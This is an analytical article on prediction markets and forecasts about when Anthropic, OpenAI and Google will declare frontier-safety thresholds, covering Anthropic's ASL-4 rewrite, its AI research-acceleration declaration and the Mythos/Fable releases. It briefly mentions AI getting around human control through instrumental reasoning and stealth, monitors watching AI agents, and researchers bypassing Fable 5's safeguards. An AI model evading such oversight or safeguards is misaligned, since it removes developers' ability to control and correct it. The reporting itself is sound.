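Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) opened on 1 July 2025. Its only forecaster gave even odds of a High rating in biology by 14 April 2026, but OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High 16 days after the question opened. The page still showed the April date in November. The matching Metaculus question on cybersecurity also had one forecaster, whose dates were 74 days too late for High and 234 days too late for Critical. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September 2026.

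These misses are a biased sample that makes forecasters look too slow. By December 2026, a forecast of August 2027 could have proved too late, if the company had already acted, but not too early. A fairer test uses only the three dates that have passed. Two were for OpenAI's High ratings, and OpenAI gave both before the forecast dates. The third comes from Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), on instrumental reasoning, Google's name for a model's ability to work out how to get around human control. That date passed without a report. About half of all events should happen before their median date, so two out of three is unremarkable.

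The questions are about a report that a system "has achieved" a level, and both of OpenAI's High ratings were precautionary, so a strict reader would wait for an unqualified statement like the one about Astra. A model at Critical is also past High, so that statement sets the latest possible date for High in cybersecurity. On this reading, the forecast of 20 April 2026 could have been as much as 134 days too early, instead of 74 days too late.

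### A curve that runs backwards

Manifold's copy of the ASL-4 question, *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, has a separate contract for each half-year, so it shows how widely the probability is spread, which a median date alone does not. A label such as "Before H1 2028" means before 1 January 2028. The table gives the prices in September 2025, when the question had four traders, and in December, when it had five.

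| ASL-4 before | September 2025 | December 2025 | Chance for the preceding half-year alone (December prices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 6% | 6% | 6% (up to the deadline) |
| 1 July 2026 | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| 1 January 2027 | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| 1 July 2027 | 29% | 35% | 15% |
| 1 January 2028 | 43% | 50% | 15% |
| 1 July 2028 | 48% | 48% | −2% |
| 1 January 2029 | 52% | 52% | 4% |
| 1 July 2029 | 55% | 55% | 3% |
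| 1 January 2030 | 59% | 59% | 4% |
| 1 July 2030 | 63% | 63% | 4% |

The December prices imply a chance of minus 2% that Anthropic reaches ASL-4 in the first half of 2028, which is impossible. The contract with a 1 July 2028 deadline pays whenever the contract with a 1 January 2028 deadline does, and also if the announcement comes between those dates, so its price should never be lower.

A trader could have profited from the mistake without any opinion about AI. Suppose each winning contract pays Ṁ100. Buying No on the January deadline for Ṁ50 and Yes on the July deadline for Ṁ48 costs Ṁ98 in total and returns at least Ṁ100. The Yes pays if the announcement comes before January, the No pays if it comes after July or never, and both pay if it comes in between.

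But the guaranteed profit is Ṁ2, which might take until 2028 to arrive, and the trader's own purchases would close the price gap after a few mana. On a busy real-money exchange, trading software would probably take even a profit this small, but this market has five traders, and none of them took it.

The contradiction appeared after September, when prices still rose steadily from one deadline to the next. Between then and December, total trading on the question grew from Ṁ845 to Ṁ884, and that Ṁ39 of trading raised the price for July 2027 by six points and the price for January 2028 by seven. Whoever bought those contracts did not buy the later ones, although anyone who thinks an announcement by the end of 2027 is more likely should also think one by mid-2028 is more likely.

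The same Ṁ39, about 4% of what Manifold gives each new account, moved the date at which the probability reaches 50% nine months earlier. In September that date was around 1 October 2028, halfway between July 2028, priced at 48%, and January 2029, priced at 52%. In December it was 1 January 2028. Setting both of the clashing prices to 49% removes the contradiction and gives a date of about 1 September 2028.

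The median date is this unstable because the probability curve is nearly flat around it. After mid-2028 the probability rises by only about four points every half-year, so a five-point error in a price shifts the median by seven or eight months. During 2027 it rises by 15 points every half-year, and the same error would shift the date by only two months. Forecasters also give the event only an even chance of happening by the median date, and in the ASL-4 market 37% of the probability is on dates after June 2030 or on never.

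The dates are also inconsistent. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) is about CBRN-4, the old novel-weapons threshold, which called for ASL-4. Its three forecasters gave a median date of 16 October 2027. If crossing that threshold brings ASL-4, the median date for ASL-4 cannot be later, yet in September Manifold's traders put it a year later.

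Adding another trigger widens the gap. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) gives even odds by 22 February 2028 for AI R&D-5, a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI development. If the two thresholds were independent, the chance of crossing at least one by that date would be at least 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, compared with Manifold's price of about 50%. The thresholds are probably linked, since a better model is closer to both, and that would lower the figure, but it should still be above 50%.

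### A level without a definition

Manifold had a market on whether Anthropic would announce by the end of 2025 that one of its systems was ASL-4 or higher, with the same ban on hedging as the main ASL-3 market. Nine traders put the chance at 6% before the release of Claude Opus 4, and *AI and Biological Risk* recorded 7% after the release of GPT-5 in August. Anthropic's first use of ASL-3 safeguards barely moved the price. Anthropic made no ASL-4 announcement by the deadline, so under the rules the market resolved No.

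The market's rules quoted Anthropic's 2023 description of ASL-4 as "not yet defined as it is too far from present systems". The market would therefore have counted anything Anthropic chose to call ASL-4, and nothing else.

In 2023 Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the company's policy, updated eight days before the release, still did not publicly define ASL-4, even though Anthropic said it had "ruled out" that Opus 4 needed the ASL-4 standard. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 text was outdated because Anthropic had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. The company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4.

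Both sides had a point. The 2025 policy described abilities that could call for ASL-4, including CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5. But the original promise was more specific, and it also covered tests that would warn Anthropic when a model was getting close to those abilities. The policy did not contain such tests. Anthropic had disclosed the change, though only in a marked-up PDF linked from its page of past versions. It had kept its rule that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them.

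The incomplete definition made forecasting harder. The Metaculus question relied on the three thresholds, but according to its background text, one of them, AI R&D-4 (automating the work of an entry-level researcher), might not require ASL-4 on its own. Outsiders also didn't know what ASL-4 safeguards would consist of, so they couldn't estimate how long the safeguards would take to build.

### The rewrite of February 2026

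On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped ASL-4 instead of defining it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined", hoping to fill them in as it learned more. It found instead that thresholds are blurry. Quick biology tests could no longer show that the risk was low, and neither they nor slower laboratory studies could show that it was high.

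Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but judged that uncertain results and a political climate hostile to regulation had made this unlikely. Without their help, it thought the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 so that it would be easy to satisfy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

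Anthropic divided its policy into the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do and those it thinks the whole industry should take. A public roadmap sets safety goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as binding.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff generally understood ASL-4 to mean protecting the model's weights from state-backed thieves, and perhaps making its safeguards hold up against such attackers too. Anthropic's leadership saw a "reasonable probability" that models would cross the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years.

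Two years from that date is February 2028, close to the Metaculus dates of October 2027 and February 2028. The agreement is loose, because a "reasonable probability" could be well below 50%. But Karnofsky's account shows that "reaching ASL-4" combined two events with very different chances. It was plausible that a model could cross a threshold by the end of 2027, but not that ASL-4 safeguards would be working by then unless Anthropic stopped training. A company whose model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready would have to pause, break its policy or rewrite it, so traders who expected the abilities to arrive on time should have put a large probability on a rewrite.

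Karnofsky also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, because declaring otherwise would have required Anthropic to slow down or pause on its own. Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but the pressure made Anthropic less likely to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, even if it had. The rewrite removed much of that requirement, which makes a declaration more likely, but it also retired the name the questions used.

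Critics object that companies find reasons to do what suits them, so rules should bind them as tightly as possible in advance. Some asked why Anthropic should be the first to give up the old ambition, and whether this would start a race to the bottom. The article on the 2025 dispute had already raised the question of what a commitment means if a company can retract it without public scrutiny. Other critics suggested that Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it needed its escape clause, which allowed changes if competitors did not follow similar rules.

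Karnofsky replies that no leading AI company would pause much on its own because of such a policy, so admitting this does little harm. Waiting until the last minute to invoke the clause would have taught other companies that they can scrap a commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient, and staff would have had to work to two incompatible plans in the meantime.

The disagreement depends on whether the old promise would have changed what Anthropic did once it applied. If Karnofsky is right that Anthropic would not have paused, the promise was distorting the company's judgement without any benefit. But the pressure he describes is evidence that people inside the company took the promise seriously, and critics can fairly say that Anthropic removed it when it became hard to keep. Anthropic did at least make the change publicly and before any model had crossed the threshold, which makes it easier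 to defend than a change made after one had.

### What the rewrite did to the open questions

None of the Anthropic questions included an outcome for the company abolishing the level. The ASL-4 date market has passed its January and July 2026 deadlines without a report, and a third deadline falls at the end of December. After that, the market's resolution will depend on someone deciding what counts as ASL-4, because the policy no longer includes that level.

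The CBRN-4 question, which stays open until 2036, has a similar problem. Its nearest successor, CB-2, is worded differently, so a report on CB-2 might or might not settle it. The AI research question, which closes in 2041, already faces a harder case because it asks about an AI system and Anthropic's November 2026 declaration named no model. If the declaration counts, the two forecasters' dates were nine months too late for AI R&D-4 and 15 months too late for AI R&D-5. If it doesn't, their dates are still in the future.

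Anyone asking about ASL-4 now has to describe it. FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to produce forecasts, did this in *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, and put the probability of Yes at 78%. The question resolves Yes if, before 21 May 2027, Anthropic formally states that a model has crossed any of its next thresholds, in weapons, cyberattacks or AI research, or turns on equivalent safeguards. These conditions are easier to meet than those of the 2025 question, which did not count a cyberattack threshold. According to FutureSearch, Claude Mythos 5.2 was still in the lower of Anthropic's two cyber tiers in November because it could not carry out novel attacks by itself. FutureSearch also said that another change in Anthropic's terminology could lead to a No.

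### Google's research levels

The definitions of Google's thresholds have changed less. The 2025 framework defined autonomy level 1 as a model that can fully automate AI research at a cost competitive with people using AI tools, and uplift level 1 as a substantial speedup in AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. The six forecasters on Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) expected Google to report both in February 2029, with full automation 13 days earlier. That order is odd, because AI could double the pace of research while people still do part of the work, but the gap is too small to mean much with only six forecasters.

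Manifold's traders expected full automation much sooner. In Manifold's *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1"*, which uses the Metaculus criteria, the price was 45% for a report before July 2027 and 55% for one before January 2028. That gives an even-odds date of about 1 October 2027, 16 months before the Metaculus one. The market had four traders, up from three two weeks earlier. The Ṁ50 traded in those two weeks lowered the chance for the end of 2025 from 16% to 11% and changed no other price. The price for a report before July 2028 was also 55%, which implies no chance of a report in the first half of that year.

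When the questions opened, Google could easily rule these levels out. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far below human experts on RE-Bench, a machine-learning engineering benchmark, so Google argued that it could not automate research or speed it up much. That argument stopped working for the strongest models within months, since the best score passed the expert reference by the end of 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, allows Google to judge the research levels partly by how much AI is speeding up its own work. This is a better measure than a benchmark, but outsiders can't see it, which gives them less to base forecasts on.

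In October 2026 Google applied the framework to Gemini 4 Argon. According to FutureSearch, the model card lists both research levels, now called automation and acceleration, as "CCL not reached". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end speed-up of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved.

Google was less sure about other dangers. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" Google's first critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information. Google said the same of a lower-tier level for stealth and situational awareness, which largely overlaps with the old instrumental reasoning levels. This wording is weaker than OpenAI's wording about Astra in August, and a question about whether Google had reached a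 level should not resolve Yes because of it.

FutureSearch put the chance that Google reports crossing a machine-learning research threshold by the end of 2027 at 31%, because Google was still well short of even its alert thresholds. That fits the Metaculus median of February 2029 and is far below Manifold's 55%, although Manifold's traders were betting only on full automation. Argon's result favours the lower figure. But FutureSearch has previously expected Google to move more slowly than it did. It forecast the general release of Gemini 4 for June 2027, with an 80% range starting in March 2027, and Google released it on 13 October 2026.

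## Anthropic's November 2026 declaration on AI research

Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met its own AI research threshold, four weeks after Google released a model that had reached neither of Google's research levels. The announcement appeared in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, and Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Metaculus forecasters' median dates for the two older thresholds that the new one replaced were August 2027 and February 2028. Anthropic based its declaration on progress it expected and named no model, so the declaration did not clearly settle any of the open forecasting questions.

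### What the threshold requires

A company can meet Anthropic's threshold in either of two ways. One is to have a model that could stand in for all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other depends on how fast its models are improving, and applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" the pace to double, with AI doing much of the work. Zinner sets out the conditions in the policy:

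- A doubling means "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years at ...".
- Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

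Doubling progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified the distinction in April 2026, after readers pointed out that the February wording could mean either. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast. Staff probably overestimate their own gains, and researchers who write code faster still have to wait for experiments and share the same computers.

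The word "expect" lets Anthropic act before the evidence is complete. Benchmark scores show a faster trend only after the research behind it is done, and Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". But the word also makes the date of a declaration harder to forecast, because the date depends on the company's private predictions about its own models.

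Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, which it calls "moonshot R&D", and to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything". It would then record all critical AI development and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to check systematically whether its models behave as intended, and to test them internally well enough to find more jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic would describe its progress in Risk Reports, subject to outside review.

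These safeguards have no single starting date, unlike the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic turned on for one model on one day. Anthropic had launched the security projects by 2 April 2026, seven months before it declared the threshold met. By August, a monitor was checking every action of the roughly 30,000 AI agents at work on its most-used internal platform before the action took effect, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

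### From the August report to the November filing

In the spring, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its findings on this risk. According to the review, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that offered little evidence about the level of risk, and had missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

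In August, Anthropic wrote in its next Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this than before, because models were scoring too well on its most concrete tests for the tests to measure further gains. Anthropic was less certain still in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

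METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

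Meanwhile, Anthropic was revising its prospectus. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it said that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 10 November it removed the statement about current models and declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not give a date for the expected doubling or identify the future models, and it was still assessing the data.

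Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and judged, with some uncertainty, that it did not meet the threshold. There is no public evidence that the company's models or research changed much between 2 and 10 November. The company more likely changed its mind about data it already had, perhaps because METR had published its own assessment in between. Lawyers and regulators may also have influenced the wording. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that companies often revise such filings in response to comments from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, although many changes have other causes.

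### Had the pace doubled?

The main evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR studied scores for released and unreleased models, figures on staff and computing power, and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's combined index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking all the evidence together, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3).

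Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drop to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Tasks with clear answers are also only part of AI research, while the threshold concerns progress in AI capabilities as a whole.

Outsiders had little chance of seeing the change because much of the evidence comes from three internal models that finished training between July and October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Claude Mythos appeared. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

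METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. That share affects Anthropic's first comparison, which is with the pace it would expect without AI. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2. The actual pace is then 1.67 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), and would have to reach 2.4 to count as a doubling. This is only a rough illustration, and Anthropic may work out its baseline differently, but a speed-up that METR called "about twice" could fall short of the company's definition.

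Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) contains the full statement.

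Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of expected progress, so it did not have to decide whether 1.9 or 1.97 was close enough to two. The same reasoning could have supported a declaration in August, when its private estimate was already just below two. METR found no clear bottlenecks that would stop the pace from rising further. Anthropic could therefore reasonably have declared the threshold met at any point from July to November, and its judgement determined the date.

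### Forecasts of a different event

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had put the chance of "near" full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%. Her post on Planned Obsolescence counts this as having happened if firing all the technical staff of the leading AI company on 31 December 2026 would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. When she wrote the forecast, she thought such a firing would make progress "basically grind to a halt".

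Anthropic's threshold can be met long before Cotra's event. Suppose AI has doubled a company's pace from 1 to 2, but the pace would drop to 0.3 if the staff left, because people still choose the goals and catch the mistakes. The company has met the threshold on pace but is far from Cotra's event, which would require a pace above 1.5 without the staff. Her event should almost always meet Anthropic's threshold, since AI that can replace nearly all the researchers satisfies the threshold's other route or comes very close. The reverse doesn't follow, so someone who agreed with her 10% should have given the threshold a higher probability.

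Cotra's event also requires no announcement, and a forecast about future models can't trigger it. After reading METR's assessment in November, she thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is consistent with her 10%. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but worked fully autonomously in none of it. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing its researchers. Cotra's event is therefore very unlikely to happen by the end of December.

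Forecasts of the speed-up itself were too low. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, according to thezvi. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees work four times as fast. That may still be right, even though employees later reported a 12-fold gain on their own tasks, because such a gain need not be worth as much to the company.

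In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%, Futunn reported. The term usually refers to AI that designs and develops its own successor with little or no human help, which is much closer to Cotra's event than to the threshold Anthropic declared met.

### FutureSearch's 78%

As of 25 November 2026, FutureSearch gave a 78% chance that Anthropic would make an "ASL-4-equivalent" declaration before 21 May 2027. The question resolves Yes if Anthropic either formally states that a model has crossed one of its next thresholds or turns on equivalent safeguards.

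FutureSearch's AI system collects documents such as filings, system cards and news reports, writes an argument with citations, and ends with a probability. No traders are involved, so nobody can profit by correcting the number, and its usefulness depends on the quality of the argument. In its published explanation, FutureSearch gives no earlier figure, but it says the prospect of new Risk Reports, and of other companies confirming that AI is speeding up research, "marginally increased" the estimate, which suggests that it had been slightly lower. The evidence about other companies deserves little weight, because FutureSearch concedes that their statements could not settle a question about Anthropic.

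The filing of 10 November did not settle the question because Anthropic declared that the company had met the threshold, while the question asks whether a *model* has. This left several routes to Yes:

- Anthropic could activate the safeguards that go with the AI research threshold, which FutureSearch considers the most likely route.
- It could state that a particular model has crossed the AI research threshold. FutureSearch thinks this has become less likely because Anthropic increasingly assesses its research as a whole.
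- It could declare that a model has crossed the novel-weapons threshold or reached the upper cyber tier. Both seem less likely, because Mythos 5.2 reached neither.

The three factors introduced earlier (capability, declaration and wording) can be applied to each route. The figures below are illustrative guesses, not FutureSearch's.

| Route to Yes | Condition reached | Anthropic announces it | Announcement fits the wording | Probability |
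|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for the AI research threshold | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 56% |
| A named model crosses the AI research threshold | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 19% |
| A model crosses the novel-weapons or upper cyber threshold | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 17% |

If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − (0.44 × 0.81 × 0.83), or about 70%. The chance is lower because the routes are not fully independent, since a company reluctant to make formal statements would be reluctant on all three.

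The condition for the safeguards route has a probability of 1 because Anthropic has already declared the threshold met. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about wording, specifically whether the announcement counts as "activation". If the probability that it does falls from 0.70 to 0.40, the total drops to 54%. If it rises to 0.90, the total is 81%. With the other numbers unchanged, matching FutureSearch's 78% requires a probability of about 0.84. Someone could accept every claim FutureSearch makes about Anthropic's research and still forecast 55% because they expect whoever settles the question to read it strictly.

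### Reasons to go higher or lower

The target dates in Anthropic's roadmap favour Yes. The roadmap sets 1 January 2027 as the target for comprehensive monitoring of the company's AI development and 15 January for a framework on the pace of that development. The targets aren't binding, but Anthropic completed two of its roadmap goals within six weeks of publishing the first version in February 2026, and it already monitors its agents.

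Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months and published the last in August, so the next is due by about mid-February. It would have to be more than three months late to miss the deadline. FutureSearch lists such a delay as a risk, but the risk seems small. McCandlish also promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish a report "in the coming weeks" on where it stood against its policy and on new safety measures. Anthropic should therefore have several occasions to make a qualifying announcement.

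The declaration doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will activate the safeguards. Anthropic may only report that a monitoring project has reached its next stage, just as it announced in April that the security projects had started. FutureSearch overstates Anthropic's commitment by calling the safeguards mandatory. The policy presents them as the company's plans, and Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry unless others do. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic planned to have the safeguards in place by the time it reached the threshold. If it already has some of them, it may never announce that it is activating them.

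FutureSearch also expects a newly listed company to be more careful about formal declarations. That concern is reasonable for the weapons threshold, since declaring that a product could help people build novel weapons invites lawsuits and restrictions, but it is less convincing for AI research. thezvi concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Faster research is a safety warning but also good news for shareholders. A listed company can be sued for hiding a known risk, which gives Anthropic another reason to disclose. Anthropic was more candid in each version of its filings, even in the two weeks when it had the most to lose from alarming investors.

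It is hard to tell how investors reacted to the declaration. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares on 10 November, and the same amendment set the offering's price range at $70 to $78 a share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Prediction markets had lowered their estimate of the company's value by about 4% after the October filing, but thezvi attributes this to disappointing quarterly revenue. When the shares began trading on 19 November, the offering was the largest on record, raising $81 billion, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. The declaration evidently didn't deter buyers, though it may have affected the price they were willing to pay.

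Anthropic updated its policy three times between the February 2026 rewrite and the end of May, and two of those updates changed the text of a threshold. At that rate, it is likely to reword a threshold again before 21 May. In its 2 November filing, Anthropic told investors that it was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Unlike the 2025 questions on ASL-4, this question has some protection against a change of name because it includes the word "equivalent". The word helps less if Anthropic starts judging the company as a whole and stops saying whether individual models have crossed a threshold.

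The 25 November forecast also predates a change in Anthropic's plans. On 30 November the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, and paused general releases of new frontier models. The delay makes it more likely that the January security work will finish on time and that Anthropic will describe it publicly. It also leaves less time for a new model to cross the weapons or cyber thresholds before the deadline. Most of the probability comes from the safeguards route, so the delay probably raises the total slightly, but only if whoever resolves the question accepts such measures as equivalent to the old ASL-4.

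## Real-money markets on the release of Claude Mythos

Nobody can trade on FutureSearch's question about Anthropic's next thresholds, and neither Kalshi nor Polymarket seems to have listed a real-money version. Struct's *Anthropic Markets*, a 27 April 2026 copy of Polymarket's contracts on the company, opens with bets on Anthropic's funding, its stock market value, its models' benchmark scores and how often Claude would go down in May, but none on a safety level.

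Two contracts have come close. On 10 October Polymarket advertised a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors that this was too high to ignore, but gave neither the amount traded nor the bid and ask, so the 40% could reflect a handful of small bets. Anthropic announced a training delay on 30 November, a month after the deadline. The other contract was on whether the US government would remove public access to another Anthropic model in 2026. It stood at 31 cents in July on $10,400 of trading, according to Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026?*

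Traders have bet far more on when companies will publicly release models they are holding back for safety reasons. The main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

### One model, two names

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations, because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. The group later grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. On 9 June the company released two successors that share an underlying model. Claude Fable 5 is for the general public and has safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, only to approved organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the public version came less than three months after Anthropic restricted the original model.

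Three days later, Anthropic disabled access to both models for everyone after the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar it from providing them to any foreign national, including those living in the United States, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

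Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls in a letter dated 30 June (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). On 1 July Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return gradually and that the company could offer Mythos 5 to US organisations.

Anthropic has kept the two names separate since then. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It did the same with version 5.2 on 9 November, Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reported. By then the public had received three Mythos-class models, all named Fable.

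### Two exchanges, one release

Polymarket opened its market on 27 March, a day after a data leak revealed that Mythos existed. The original rules, preserved in Struct's *Claude Mythos released by…?*, required the model to be available to the general public. They also required that it be named "Claude Mythos" or that Anthropic or credible reporting confirm it was the leaked model. In late April traders put the chance of such a release by 30 June at 25%.

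Kalshi's rules were shorter. The contract paid if Anthropic released "a model called Mythos" to the public, "outside of a closed beta", before the deadline. A release limited to an expensive subscription also counted. ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic release Mythos by 2025?* (2026), which covers these 2026 contracts despite its title, records prices on 3 June, six days before Fable 5 came out. *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026), an analysis for a betting-advice site, gives the order book for 1 September.

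| Public Mythos before | Price on 3 June | Bid and ask on 1 September | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | 21% | | Settled No |
| 1 August 2026 | 68% | | Settled No |
| 1 September 2026 | 80% | | Settled No; last trade at 5 cents |
| 1 October 2026 | 83% | 1 and 6 cents | Mythos still restricted at the deadline |
| 1 November 2026 | 94% | 9 and 12 cents | Mythos still restricted at the deadline |
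| 1 December 2026 | 87% | 14 and 18 cents | Deadline passed after the 5.2 release |
| 1 January 2027 | 89% | 15 and 24 cents | Open in early December, unless Kalshi settled it early |

The June prices contradict each other in the same way as those in the play-money ASL-4 market, since the later January contract cost less than the November one. On paper, buying No on November and Yes on January cost 95 cents for a guaranteed dollar, but the prices may have come from old trades that nobody would repeat. The seven contracts had attracted only about $68,000 in total.

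The year-end contract was at 90% on 8 June on Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, a page that offers Kalshi's contracts to users of a crypto wallet. On 10 June it was at 28%, according to the forecasting site Octagon AI. Between those dates Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public, as traders had expected, but the contract required the model to be released under the name Mythos.

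On Polymarket, the price of Yes rose to 99.9 cents after the same release because the exchange changed its rules. Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull'arrivo di Claude Mythos* reports that, shortly after Fable 5 came out, Polymarket added that any model Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class" would count. Traders had staked almost $3 million by then, and many were furious, objecting that Fable 5 was far more limited than the model in the leak.

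They had a good case. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 was an update of Mythos Preview with new restrictions, so it was hard to call it the leaked model under the old rules. Someone who had bought No after reading those rules carefully lost money because of a sentence added later. But people had traded to predict when the public would get this kind of AI, and now it had. Polymarket should have settled the question before 9 June, while nobody knew which side the answer would favour.

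Polymarket continued to treat the two names as referring to the same model. Orrery quotes a later contract, on when Anthropic would restore access after the government's directive, that describes the model as "Claude Fable 5", also known as "Claude Mythos". On 10 June, prices implied near-certainty on one exchange and about a one-in-four chance on the other, although there was no disagreement about the facts.

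### September: one set of contracts pays

Kalshi kept its rules and listed a second set of contracts, on when Anthropic would release its next Mythos-class model. Any model with Mythos or Fable in its name counted, except Fable 5. When Anthropic announced the 5.1 models on 1 September, Kalshi settled the October and November contracts in this set as Yes the same afternoon. The contracts on a public release of Mythos stayed open.

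Hari attributes the difference to the rule about who may use the model. But both sets of contracts contain the same sentence on public access, and Mythos 5.1 did not meet that requirement in either set. The second set paid out because it also counted Fable 5.1, which anyone with a subscription could use.

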